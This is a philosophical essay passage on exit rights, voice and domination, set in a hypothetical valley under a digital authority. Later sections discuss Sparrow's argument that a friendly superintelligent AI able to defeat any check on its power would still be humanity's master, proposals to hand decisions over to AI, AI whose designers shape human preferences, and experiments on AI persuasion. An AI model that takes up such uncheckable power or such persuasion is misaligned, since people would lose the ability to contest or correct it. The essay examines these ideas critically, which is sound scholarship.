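Rulers sometimes want people to leave. The East German government encouraged some of its most outspoken opponents to emigrate. Hirschman, quoted by Gehlbach, called this "forced exit to reduce voice". Lowenstein says that Cuba's government tolerated some emigration to make unrest less likely. In *Controlling Voice and Loyalty* (2025), Larratt-Smith and Leon trace the regulation of emigration in Latin America from the colonial period to the present. They find that governments have restricted, permitted or encouraged emigration depending on the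 type of regime and on who wanted to go, partly to maximise loyalty to themselves.

Gehlbach's model shows why a selfish ruler might open the border. Suppose the directors and the townspeople are dividing something worth 1. If the townspeople left, each side would get 0.1. If they stay without organising, the directors offer them 0.1, just enough to keep them. If they organise, the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, so each gets 0.5. Organising reduces the townspeople's payoff by 0.3, leaving them with 0.2. This is more than the 0.1 they would get otherwise, so they organise.

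Now suppose leaving becomes easier and is worth 0.4. Organising would get the townspeople 0.65, or 0.35 after costs, which is less than the 0.4 the directors must now offer them anyway. So they don't organise, and the directors keep 0.6 instead of 0.5. Both sides are better off for now, but the townspeople no longer have an organisation if the border closes again. The directors could do better still by letting out only the organisers and continuing to offer everyone else 0.1.

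Emigration may not be all bad for the people who stay. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War that found fewer socialist votes where emigration was higher. But many of the European states that people were leaving also extended the right to vote during the nineteenth century, and he suggests that governments may have found this safer once some of the most discontented people had gone. Neither this conjecture about timing nor the other cases show how much longer emigration keeps an autocrat in power, but they are better evidence that rulers see it as useful.

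An authority that needed nobody would lose nothing if its critics left, so it would have even more reason to let them go. An open border would therefore be weak evidence that it was benign.

Rulers can also remove critics by promoting them. In Hirschman's view, letting a talented few rise can secure the domination of everyone else better than rigid class divisions would. He mentions Tokugawa Japan, which was stable for two centuries and where upper-class families sometimes adopted promising children from lower classes. The directors could likewise offer the valley's best organiser a well-paid job.

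### When being trapped helps

People who can't leave may fight harder. Suppose the company doubles the price of heating in January, and no one in the valley can move away or keep warm by other means. Every household has the same grievance, so a protest that starts in one street could spread quickly. People who have lived side by side for years also know whom they can trust. Hirschman made a similar point about the owners of capital. In the largest countries, where they felt they had nowhere else to take their money, he expected them to accept more reforms and put more effort into influencing public opinion.

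The formal models leave out most of this. Gehlbach assumes that people manage to organise whenever they would benefit from it, and calls this his key assumption. In the Clark, Golder and Golder game, every player knows from the start what the others want. In practice, a ruler may not know how much people can bear until they begin to protest, and may retreat at the first sign of trouble.

If this objection is right, people may have influence when leaving is very easy, because their threats to leave are credible, and when it is impossible, because they act together. In between, both sources of influence may be weak, because leaving is too hard for most people to threaten it convincingly, but the most capable and the angriest still leave. Making it slightly easier to leave could then make things worse for those who stay.

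This is a serious objection where a government wants its people's support or can learn from their complaints. But being trapped doesn't guarantee solidarity, as the long quiet after 1961 suggests. Solidarity sways an indifferent ruler only if the ruler would suffer for ignoring it. An authority that read everyone's messages could find the organisers before the first march, so the people of the valley would be unwise to give up a way out in the hope of becoming more united.

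### Leaving an alliance

A moderately good exit option can also weaken people's ability to hold one another to an agreement. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) models a federation whose member governments benefit if they all follow the rules, but each is tempted to cheat. They deter cheating by retaliating, for example with trade barriers, which hurts everyone for a while.

Suppose membership is worth 10 to each government in normal times but only 4 at the start of a round of retaliation, counting the recovery that follows. If independence is worth 2, every member stays through the bad years, and the threat of retaliation works. If it is worth 12, they all leave and are better off. If it is worth 7, every member prefers a healthy union to independence but would leave rather than go through retaliation. The members must then either make retaliation milder, which leads to more cheating,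 or let the union break up and get only 7 each. Either way, they would have been better off without the option to leave. Bednar concludes that when a thriving union is worth more than independence, its members should voluntarily make leaving as costly as they can.

Her model is about governments policing one another, not people resisting a ruler, but a similar problem could arise if the ten towns agreed to stop paying the company until it refunded its unfair fines. A town that could get a tolerable deal of its own might drop out as soon as the lights went off, and the other towns might never start the boycott if they expected this. They could do better by agreeing on a heavy penalty for any town that settled separately. But the penalty should only make it harder to leave the boycott. If the towns also made it harder for people to move out of the valley, the directors could safely ignore even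 a baker they needed.

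## What makes an exit real

The directors have never closed the road over the mountains, so when the baker complains about her fine, they can reply that she is free to leave and has accepted their rules by staying. People once defended the authority of kings with the same argument. The Scottish philosopher David Hume answered in *Of the Original Contract* that staying shows consent only if a person thinks her allegiance is a matter of choice, and that people born under a government generally think they owe it obedience from birth.

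He also doubted that most people were free to leave. A poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can hardly choose freely to leave his country. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and whose staying aboard therefore doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

Hume thought people could still owe their governments obedience, but that authority must usually rest on something other than consent, because real consent had been so rare. The directors may still have a case for obedience, perhaps that the valley needs courts, but the baker's presence is no evidence for it. The closest thing to silent consent that Hume could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, whereas the baker was born in the valley.

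A right to leave is *formal* if it means only that no rule forbids leaving. An exit is *real* if a person could use it to reach a tolerable life that the authority doesn't control.

### One missing condition at a time

We can find out what a real exit requires by imagining that the baker has everything she might need to leave except one thing, and checking whether she is stuck.

A woman with savings, an open road and friends in the next valley can move there, but if the same company runs the courts and the bank in both places, its directors can still fine her. Hume made a similar point about people who leave their country to settle an empty region, whose prince would still call them his subjects. To escape an authority, she needs a destination outside its reach, and under a singleton there would be none.

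A resident may have an independent town to go to beyond the mountains but lack permission to leave, because a patrol turns her back on the road. According to Hume, Rome under Tiberius treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the Muscovites once banned all travel on pain of death. The patrol may also serve the town beyond the mountains, which may have asked for it. *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State* (Macklin, 2024) argues that limits on leaving, imposed by the countries that migrants come from or pass through, have become a way for European Union states to control immigration.

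The patrol might let a traveller leave even though the only road out crosses a glacier that kills half the people who try it. The man on Hume's ship is in this position, since nobody would stop him from jumping, but he would drown. For an exit to be real, the harm or loss from leaving must therefore be *bearable*, though it is hard to say how much is bearable. The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, whose work *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) criticises, points out that an employer who raises a worker's wage also raises the cost of leaving the job, and does nothing wrong. But a raise makes staying better without making the world outside any worse, whereas a toll of a year's income on the mountain road would make leaving worse. The glacier also makes leaving worse, although nobody put it there. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* holds that interference by other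 people differs less from natural obstacles in how it damages our options than philosophers usually suppose. That seems right for a traveller deciding whether to cross, though the difference matters more when she is deciding whom to blame.

Now suppose the journey is short and cheap, but her savings exist only as entries in the valley's bank, which won't transfer them, so she arrives with nothing. A real exit needs *means that she can take along*. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of two men expelled from a colony of Hutterites, a religious community whose members own property in common. The court rejected the men's claim to a share of the property and upheld the group's religious autonomy. Under a rule like that, someone could work in a colony for thirty years, be free to leave at any time, and own almost nothing when she did. Skills are means too, which is why it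 matters that Hume's artisan speaks no foreign language.

Baccarini and Perhat imagine a woman called Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she doesn't know that there is anywhere else to live. She lacks *knowledge of the alternatives*. An authority that chose what people read could put everyone in her position without stopping anyone from leaving, for example by letting them believe that the far towns were starving. It is also dangerous for people to believe they can leave when they can't. If the baker makes that mistake, she may put off complaining, organising or saving.

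The far town's officials may also send her back. People have a recognised human right to leave any country, but not to enter another. Some philosophers think the interests behind the right to leave also support a right to immigrate. Governments have not accepted this, so a usable exit still depends on *a destination that will admit her*.

Suppose it does, and she opens a new bakery. A month later, the directors persuade the town to hand her over, or they start fining her sister. She lacked *safety afterwards*. Hume describes a subject who leaves, takes a commission from another prince and is captured by the old one. If the old prince spared him, it was because princes had agreed to be lenient to avoid reprisals, not because the law required it. That protection depended on each ruler fearing the others, and an authority that feared none of its neighbours would have no such reason to leave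 emigrants alone.

The last case is the most common. The baker could manage all of this alone, but she has a six-year-old son, and her father needs a treatment that only the valley's clinic provides. If the directors keep the boy, or the far town admits only workers, she can leave only by abandoning them. So a real exit needs *provision for children and dependants*. The boy can't leave by himself now, and whether he can leave at twenty depends on what he learns before then, so this is the one condition that somebody has to start meeting years in advance.

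### How good the destination has to be

Several of these conditions rest on a vague standard, such as a "tolerable" life or a "bearable" cost. Two characters invented by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz help clarify such standards. One is a man trapped in a pit. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can decide only trivial things, such as whether to sleep now or a little later. The other is a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thought that neither had adequate options for running their own life, even though both make choices all day.

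Across the mountains, the baker might end up in a camp that feeds refugees but forbids them to work, where she would live rather like the man in the pit. Or she might end up in a town where she had no papers and moved every week to avoid arrest, which would be closer to the hunted woman's life. Wall adds that the number of options is a poor measure, because the options also have to include something the person thinks is worth doing and something that really is worth doing. A town with forty vacancies for miners, for example, offers little to a sixty-year-old baker.

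This standard differs from that of a credible exit, which is one that a person would rather take than stay and be ignored. Credibility depends on how leaving compares with staying, so a crueller ruler makes more exits credible. If the directors began to torture people, the baker might well prefer the glacier, and her threat to go would be entirely believable, but the torture would not have given her a better exit. A real exit must also meet a fixed minimum standard.

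Baccarini and Perhat argue that a minimum standard for a decent life need not be arbitrary, even though cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Following the political theorist Brian Barry, they argue that people everywhere have used much the same things to hurt one another, including pain, hunger, confinement and mutilation. They also retell a dispute about smallpox in India. When vaccination ended the disease, some critics lamented that the goddess who protected people from it had lost her role, and they regarded preferring health to sickness as Western. But her worshippers had prayed to her because they didn't want smallpox. The argument is convincing for the worst harms but helps less with milder ones, such as having to give up one's trade or live among people with a different religion.

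### A bare right against a realistic one

Kukathas would reject most of the conditions above. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a collection of communities that tolerate one another, with no authority in control of them all. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of the book, explains that an association makes its own rules and may enforce them on its members, and that those who won't comply leave or are excluded. The community may not enslave people or hold them by force, but it has no further duty to help them leave.

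Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village whose way of life she has never questioned. He considers her free because she may leave, even if she doesn't know it. He thinks conscience matters more to people than anything else, and some people's consciences reject the idea that everyone should examine the alternatives. A state that forced their schools to teach children how to leave would make them live by somebody else's values. He also distrusts any state that claims the authority to settle moral questions for everyone. He admits that his principles would sometimes have terrible consequences, since they would leave some children at the mercy of their groups, including groups that practise genital mutilation.

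Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) for "realistic" rights of exit. In many traditional groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry early and grow up expecting to obey, so they have fewer ways to leave if they later want to. A formal right to leave is therefore worth less to women than to men. Leaving may also be the wrong remedy. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* argues that neither state intervention nor a policy of leaving groups alone usually fits what minority women and girls need. A woman who loves her family and her religion may want a fair divorce law, and the right to leave is a poor substitute if using it means losing both.

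Baccarini and Perhat find an internal problem in Kukathas's theory. Kukathas holds that the freedom to leave is the one right a community must respect, but he lets the community deny its members the schooling and information they would need to use it. If the consciences of the majority can justify that, it is unclear why they couldn't also justify preventing members from leaving. Kukathas's example of Fatima is convenient because she is content, whereas Meliha is miserable in the same legal position.

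This dispute mixes two questions, whether a person's exit is real and who should have the power to make exits real. Okin seems clearly right on the first, because people can't use a way out they have never heard of. Kukathas's worry about the second is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Michael Otsuka proposes an archipelago in which even strict religious communities must educate their children well enough to leave and prosper elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat object that the leaders of such communities would resist, since educated members might leave, and that only a central power could make them comply. They therefore prefer an ordinary constitutional state.

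The valley example supports neither side. Kukathas assumes there are many communities, so that a person who leaves one can join another, and he opposes a supreme authority over all of them. A digital authority that offered the baker only a right to leave would be applying Kukathas's rule without the many communities that make the rule worthwhile.

### When only some can leave

So far the baker has been leaving alone. Her exit may look quite different if her neighbours want to leave too.

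The political philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone may pick it up and leave, but the door opens just far enough for one person and then shuts for good. If nobody tries to leave, each of the ten is free to do so, because nobody would get in the way. But each has this freedom only as long as the other nine don't use theirs, and at least nine must stay in the room. Cohen called this collective unfreedom and thought it described workers under capitalism. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) defended the claim that each worker is free to leave the working class, since there are more ways out than workers trying to take them, even though workers are not free to leave as a class.

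The room is a problem for anyone who measures a society's freedom by adding up the freedom of its members, because the sum appears to be the same as in a room with an open door. We could instead count a person as free only if she could leave whatever the others did, which would mean that nobody in the room is free. But that test is too strict for ordinary life, since it would also mean that nobody is free to take the last empty seat on a bus. In practice, the important question is how many people are likely to want to leave at once.

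Suppose each of the ten towns has 2,000 people, and the outside world can admit only 2,000 of the 20,000. On the scale from the baker's game with the directors, staying and accepting the fine is worth 0 to the baker. Suppose arriving safely is worth 0.3 to her and a failed attempt is worth −0.1, because she gives up her shop before she applies. If officials allocate the places by lottery, her chance of getting one depends on how many people apply.

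| People who try to leave | Chance of a place | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 10% | −0.06 |

If no more than 2,000 people apply to leave, all of them can, and the directors can truthfully say that nobody has ever been refused. If more than 8,000 apply, trying to leave is worse than staying. The exit therefore works best in quiet years, when few people need it, and fails in a year when the directors do something that makes the whole valley want to go. The baker can learn little about such a year from a long record of successful departures.

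A lottery is also the fairest case. If the far towns choose whom to admit, they will probably take the surgeon and the young engineers first. If the directors hand out the places, they gain a new favour to grant or withhold. If the places go to one entire town, families and friends in the other nine have a reason to oppose the plan, although it harms nobody directly.

### Air from one supplier

Exit is hardest where people can't survive outdoors. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that settlements in space would be unusually prone to tyranny, because whoever controlled the production of air could control the people who depended on it. No such settlement exists, so this is conjecture, but it rests on simple physical facts.

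Suppose a settlement on Mars has one oxygen plant, and its owner lets people leave. The fare is affordable, and Earth is outside the owner's reach and would welcome anyone who came back. But the planets line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months, so a settler who quarrels with the owner the day after a ship leaves must breathe his air until the next one. At roughly 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, she would need about 650 kilograms of her own to wait it out, as well as equipment to remove carbon dioxide. Without that reserve, she has no real exit until the next ship leaves.

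The settler can't use the smaller forms of exit either. The baker can stop buying from a shop she dislikes or stop supplying the police canteen, but a settler who stops buying oxygen dies within minutes. A second oxygen plant under different owners would give the settler back some of that choice, even without a ship to leave on, provided the two plants didn't run on the same system.

The founders might have accepted all this in writing before they left Earth, like Hume's foreigner, who knew the laws before he settled. Wall distinguishes a life that someone has freely chosen from one in which she keeps making her own decisions. A founder who signed away the right to return would have only the first. Her children wouldn't have even that, because they would be like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep. If they had grown up in low gravity, their bodies might also be unable to cope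 with Earth.

### A person on the authority's own computers

A still harder case is a person who is software, perhaps a detailed copy of a human brain, running on computers the authority owns. Nobody knows whether such a person is possible. If she is, several of the conditions would mean something different for her.

A digital person could leave only if the authority released her file and somebody elsewhere agreed to run it. Running her could cost tens of thousands of dollars a year at 2022 prices, so she would need an income on arrival to keep running. A host might also hesitate to accept her because a refugee who can copy herself could become a thousand within a week.

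Sending a file also leaves the original where it was, whereas someone who emigrates physically leaves no copy behind. If the authority transmits a copy and keeps her running, a free person outside and a captive inside will share the same memories up to the transfer. Whether she has left depends on whether she regards the copy as herself, and philosophers disagree about that. To leave on any view, she would need the authority to delete every copy it held. She could never check this, because the authority could show her empty disks and keep another copy elsewhere. It might later wake that copy and question it, or threaten to hurt it unless the woman outside came back.

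A digital person may be unable even to ask to leave. The authority controls everything she reads, and could pause her before she finished the request or edit her so that she no longer wanted to go. This raises the larger problem of rulers who shape what people want. She would have a real exit only if someone other than the authority controlled some of the hardware she ran on, or the keys that unlocked her file, before the dispute began.

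### What happened when people tried to build exits

If every destination belongs to somebody, people may try to make a new one. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Michael Oliver, a property developer from Las Vegas, planned a Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific. Oliver had more reason than most to fear governments, as he was the only one of his immediate family to survive the Holocaust, according to the historian Raymond Craib, who discussed his book on such projects in an interview with the writer Abrahamian. Minerva was to have no taxes, and its people would pay the government for each service, including courts and police. Tonga claimed the reef and took it by force.

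*No Mods, No Masters* (Sobel and Grimmelmann, 2025), a draft paper on attempts to escape government through technology, describes a later project that failed more peacefully. In 2017 the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities with some political autonomy, signed an agreement with French Polynesia to prepare floating islands there. Nearly 1,750 people signed a petition against it. The planners saw the lagoon as empty space, but local people called it their pantry, and fishermen protested because they feared losing access to it. The agreement expired and the project stopped.

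Neither project had anywhere to go that was outside everyone else's reach. Craib found that the founders of such projects were repeatedly unprepared for the people already living nearby, though some residents supported them in the hope of money or political advantage. He also warns against dismissing the idea, because rich investors can keep trying. In Honduras, such investors found partners in the government that took power after a coup in 2009.

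In *Exit and Voice*, an opinion piece from the anarchist left, Carson complains that residents of a private city where the investors make the laws can only submit or leave. More such cities would give people a choice of owners but no say in how any of them governs. This fairly describes the purest proposals, though a city could hold elections and also make it easy to leave.

The investor Balaji Srinivasan, who popularised the term "network state", hopes that communities formed online will acquire land and eventually win recognition from existing states. Sobel and Grimmelmann report his prediction that tools such as cryptocurrency and 3D printing will let many people opt out of regulation. Until such a community has its own land, its members still sleep, eat and pay for heating in places that someone else governs. If the baker joined one, she might gain friends, savings in another currency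 and news from outside, which would help her to leave, but the valley's patrols could still come to her door.

Sobel and Grimmelmann's main finding is that exit projects come under pressure to rebuild the kind of government they fled. As a community grows, its members quarrel, somebody has to settle the quarrels, and at any large scale only bureaucracies can do this. The two think this explains why online communities that began with a dislike of rules ended up with moderators, procedures and appeals. Oliver already planned to control who could enter Minerva, refusing people with "collectivistic ideas". But Minerva and the Polynesian islands collapsed before they governed anyone, so they don't really test the claim. The American communes of the 1960s are better evidence. Lois Brand, who visited them with her husband Stewart, recalled that the men gathered to make the important decisions while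 the women minded the children and put bleach in the water to stop everyone from falling ill.

An exit can succeed even if the people who leave recreate government. If people from the valley founded a town with clerks, judges and a tedious appeals procedure, they would still have escaped as long as somebody could overrule the clerks. It would be more worrying if the new town needed electricity and payments quickly and the cheapest supplier was the company its people had just left.

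Some people have escaped without investors or agreements. Craib mentions communities founded by runaway slaves, and highland peoples who stayed beyond the reach of states that wanted to conscript or enslave them. They show that an exit can be real for people who have almost nothing. But they depended on forests and mountains where pursuers couldn't easily see or follow them, and cheap surveillance might leave few such places.

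### The ten towns, condition by condition

Suppose the valley is fairly mild. The directors allow emigration, and there are independent towns beyond the mountains. The baker could then go through the conditions like this.

| Condition | What the baker finds | Does it hold for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Destination out of reach | Other governments rule beyond the mountains; the other nine towns don't count | Yes |
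| Permission | No rule forbids leaving | Yes, until the directors change it |
| Bearable cost | A two-day bus journey for a week's income | Yes |
| Means to take along | The valley's bank limits transfers abroad to a month's income | No |
| Knowledge | A cousin writes to her from outside; most neighbours have only the system's news | Yes |
| Admission | There is one place for every ten residents | Only if few others apply |
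| Safety afterwards | The directors can fine her sister, who is staying | Doubtful |
| Children and dependants | Her son may come, but her father would lose his treatment | No |

She needs all eight conditions at the same time. If each condition held for nine people in ten, and failures were independent of one another, only 43% of the valley would have a real exit, because 0.9 to the eighth power is about 0.43. But failures probably cluster, because people without savings are also more likely to lack foreign friends and skills that employers abroad want. If the same tenth of the valley lacked everything, 90% could leave, and the remaining 2,000 people would be almost completely trapped, which an average would not show.

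One missing condition is enough to make an exit unreal, so an authority that wanted to keep people could remove whichever condition was easiest or least conspicuous to remove. A limit on bank transfers attracts less attention than a wall because it looks like ordinary financial regulation. The valley's surgeon, who has money abroad and a hospital ready to hire her, might not notice the limit. If the directors lifted it, the baker could take her savings, but she would still have to leave her father behind.

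## Whether a benevolent authority leaves people free

Suppose the directors lift the limit on bank transfers, refund the baker's fine and offer to pay for her father's treatment wherever he lives. They are now kind as well as competent, and the system interferes with people only for good reason. The baker may no longer want to leave. But nobody can overrule the directors, and philosophers disagree about whether that alone makes her unfree.

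### The kindly master

If freedom means *non-interference*, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants, and the baker has little to complain about. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, thinks this definition is mistaken. The usual counterexample is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he does as he likes only because his master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time.

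Pettit calls the slave's condition *domination*. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his definition: one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the second is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense, even if it is neither random nor cruel, when nothing forces its holders to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A government can therefore tax people without dominating them, provided they can challenge the tax and dismiss the parliament that passed it.

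The two views can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the valley's old human courts wrongly fined 40 people a year, but the towns could remove the judges. The system wrongly fines only two people a year, but nobody can remove the directors. Someone who cares only about interference should prefer the system. A republican would say that people were freer under the old courts, and has to accept 38 more wrongful fines a year in exchange for that freedom.

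In practice the disagreement is often smaller, because someone who cares only about interference can still worry about future interference. If there is a 1% chance each year that the directors turn harsh and fine all 20,000 residents, that adds an expected 200 unfair fines a year, and the old courts look better on both views. The views clearly disagree only when the master is almost certain to stay kind, which is the case Sparrow's argument is about.

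### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would not be free. His argument goes roughly like this:

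1. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never wants to.
2. Its power is arbitrary unless the people under it can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices and defeat any attempt to check its power.
4. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it can do.
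5. So a friendly superintelligent AI would still be people's master.

Sparrow takes premise 3 from writers such as Bostrom, and says he can't judge for himself how likely superintelligence is. But the argument doesn't need superintelligence. By definition, nobody can override a digital authority, so five directors with fairly ordinary software would dominate the valley too.

Premise 4 is harder to defend if somebody could guarantee that the AI would never turn against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks a guarantee about what the AI will want isn't enough, because people would be safe from its whims only if it *could not* act against them. He doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with hardwired desires would count as an agent. Hardwiring its desires could also be dangerous,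 since its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The baker would probably fail it. Even if the directors had never harmed her, she might laugh at their jokes, drop a reasonable complaint and hesitate to plan ten years ahead, because everything she has depends on their goodwill. Sparrow points out that many women and many employees already know this feeling.

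### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people but denies that this would necessarily be bad. Sparrow's wider case is that because we should want to be free, we should not want such an AI to exist. Luck thinks we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could ever dominate us for the right reasons.

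Luck challenges Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, we should therefore hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would be glad if God existed, believer or not, has to reject one of the premises. Luck looks for a difference between God and the AI that would save the argument and finds none.

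Luck also offers a thought experiment about two futures. In the first, humanity has a friendly AI that can't act against human interests. New technologies make people decadent and fearful, and they destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. The second future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops people from destroying the aliens. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

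The second future seems better, but the example assumes the AI is right. People in the valley would have only the directors' word for it, and Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. His AI also steps in to protect outsiders, and it could have the power to stop a war fleet without having the power to fine a baker. The example therefore justifies a narrow power over people better than an authority over everything they do.

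Luck also compares the AI to parents, who must be able to overrule their children in order to care for them. He claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children. But parents' power ends when their children grow up, and until then a court can overrule them.

Sparrow's claim that a friendly AI would be a master stands, since Luck never denies it. Luck instead challenges the idea that this settles whether to develop AI. He compares developing AI to boarding a plane. If even the best possible flight ends in a hijacking, we can refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. But if domination by a good ruler might be acceptable, we need to know the odds of disaster before deciding.

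### Handing over to a good ruler

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants AIs that keep revising their values as they reflect on moral philosophy. He wrote the piece as a personal guest post while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. In a later Forethought podcast, he discusses how a handover might happen: voters could elect AI representatives, digital minds could gain political rights, or people could gradually lose influence.

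One reader, commenting on the post on Forethought's website, distinguishes control over society's biggest questions from control over one's own life. The reader says most people already have almost no control over the big questions but still run their own lives. They could plausibly have more agency than today even if a benevolent emperor ruled the state.

A benevolent digital authority could improve daily life. Before it arrived, a baker may have had one vote among thousands, a two-month wait for a licence and a dangerous walk home. Kind directors could give her safe streets, a licence in an afternoon and a cheap loan for a second oven. She would lose her vote, but it hardly ever decided anything, and she would use several of the new benefits every week.

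But together the votes could remove a mayor, which protected even people who never voted. Nothing similar protects the baker's loan. Another reader replied to the proposal by citing the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi's marsh pheasant, which has to walk a hundred steps for a drink and still wouldn't choose to live in a cage.

The reader who made the point about agency also worries that nobody may be able to verify that an AI will stay aligned forever. Another participant in the discussion fears that whoever gained control of the AI would capture every institution at once. Adelstein answers that he favours a handover only to AIs that really are wise and virtuous. This limits the proposal to cases where it would work, but does not explain how anyone could recognise those cases.

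The podcast also discusses whether people should be able to reverse a handover of control to an AI. If they really could, the AI would be more like an official than a master, and it would not be a digital authority.

### Whether a real exit would end the domination

Republican theorists have mostly relied on voice to restrain power, through courts, elections and the right to complain. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that they should rely more on exit. A worker who can easily move to an equally good job has little to fear from her boss, even if she has no say in how he runs the company. Taylor therefore wants governments to encourage competition and help people with the cost of leaving, and he applies the idea to marriages and places as well as jobs.

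Suppose the baker can now leave the valley. Moving would cost her 600, and she would lose 9,000 in income while she found new customers. The directors could then take up to 9,600 from her before she would be better off leaving. If the move were free and an identical bakery with loyal customers were waiting for her, they could take almost nothing. The directors' power over her shrinks as leaving gets easier, but it disappears completely only if leaving costs her nothing.

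One objection is that a power people can flee is still unaccountable to those who stay. If the baker leaves but her father is too ill to travel, the directors can still interfere in his life. Taylor's approach would help him only if the directors needed people like his daughter enough to treat everyone well.

The exit might also depend on the directors' goodwill. If they keep it open because they are kind, they could close it when they stop being kind, so the baker's freedom to leave would be one more thing they allow her. An exit protects people from domination much better if somebody other than the directors can keep it open.

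### When people want what they can get

So far, the baker has known what she wants, but people's wants often change to fit their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the results *adaptive preferences*. The title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, and this spares him the frustration of wanting something he can't have. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might.

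If the far towns turned down the baker's application three times, she might come to feel that she had never really wanted to go. She would be sincere, but her contentment would be poor evidence that the valley is good for her. Opening the road might be a way to check, because people who stopped wanting something when they couldn't have it may want it again once they can.

The fox's wants change without anyone's help, but powerful people can also change what others want. Steven Lukes, a political theorist, distinguished three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In the valley they might look like this:

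- The mayors vote to abolish a fine, and the directors get their way anyway.
- The directors keep the fine off the agenda, so the mayors never vote on it.
- The townspeople never object to the fine, because the directors have shaped what they believe and want.

The last of these is Lukes's third dimension, and it is the hardest to study because there is no quarrel to observe. Critics object that this concept lets an outside observer dismiss people's contentment by claiming to know their real interests. They have a point, since the townspeople might accept the fine simply because it is fair. Showing that power was at work would require evidence that the directors influenced the townspeople's views and that the townspeople would otherwise have thought differently.

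### People designed to approve

Rulers have always governed people who already had their own preferences. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects this to change after AGI. He thinks most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or rulers might eventually choose the preferences of human children too. He considers it much more likely that the population of a future dictatorship would sincerely endorse the regime, because somebody had designed them to, than that most would secretly hate it, as people tend to imagine. A ruler would not need to watch a population designed this way.

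Nobody can do this to people today, so his claim is conjecture. It also describes something different from adaptive preferences. The baker once wanted to leave and might want to again if the road opened, while someone designed to love the valley never wanted anything else and wouldn't change her mind if it did.

If directors could design residents to stay, departure rates would be useless as evidence of how well a valley is run. Suppose an observer thinks a valley is equally likely to be well run or badly run. From experience with ordinary people, she expects few departures from 80% of well-run valleys and 20% of badly run ones. If she sees few departures, she should raise her estimate that the valley is well run from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that good and bad directors alike design their residents, so that 99% of both kinds of valley have few departures. Seeing few departures should then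 leave her estimate at 50%. Directors who feared that having no departures would look suspicious could even design a few residents to leave.

If residents were designed to approve of the authority, the eyeball test would fail in the same way. Sparrow's use of the test assumes that people can usually tell whether others dominate them. A designed resident could look any director in the eye, but only because her designers had made her unafraid.

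People might also give up their own ability to change their minds. MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, or that social pressure could push people to fix their views permanently. The person who made the choice consented to it, but it is much less clear that her consent still counts forty years later, when she can no longer reconsider.

A want can be genuine even if other people instilled it, since every child gets some of her wants from parents, schools and neighbours. But these influences compete with one another and often fail, and children rebel against them. A ruler who could choose a child's wants precisely, and who benefited from the result, would have a power that no parent has had.

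### What AI does to people's views now

Current AI can change people's opinions, at least briefly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which it was. The table shows how far their views moved compared with those of people who chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

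| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
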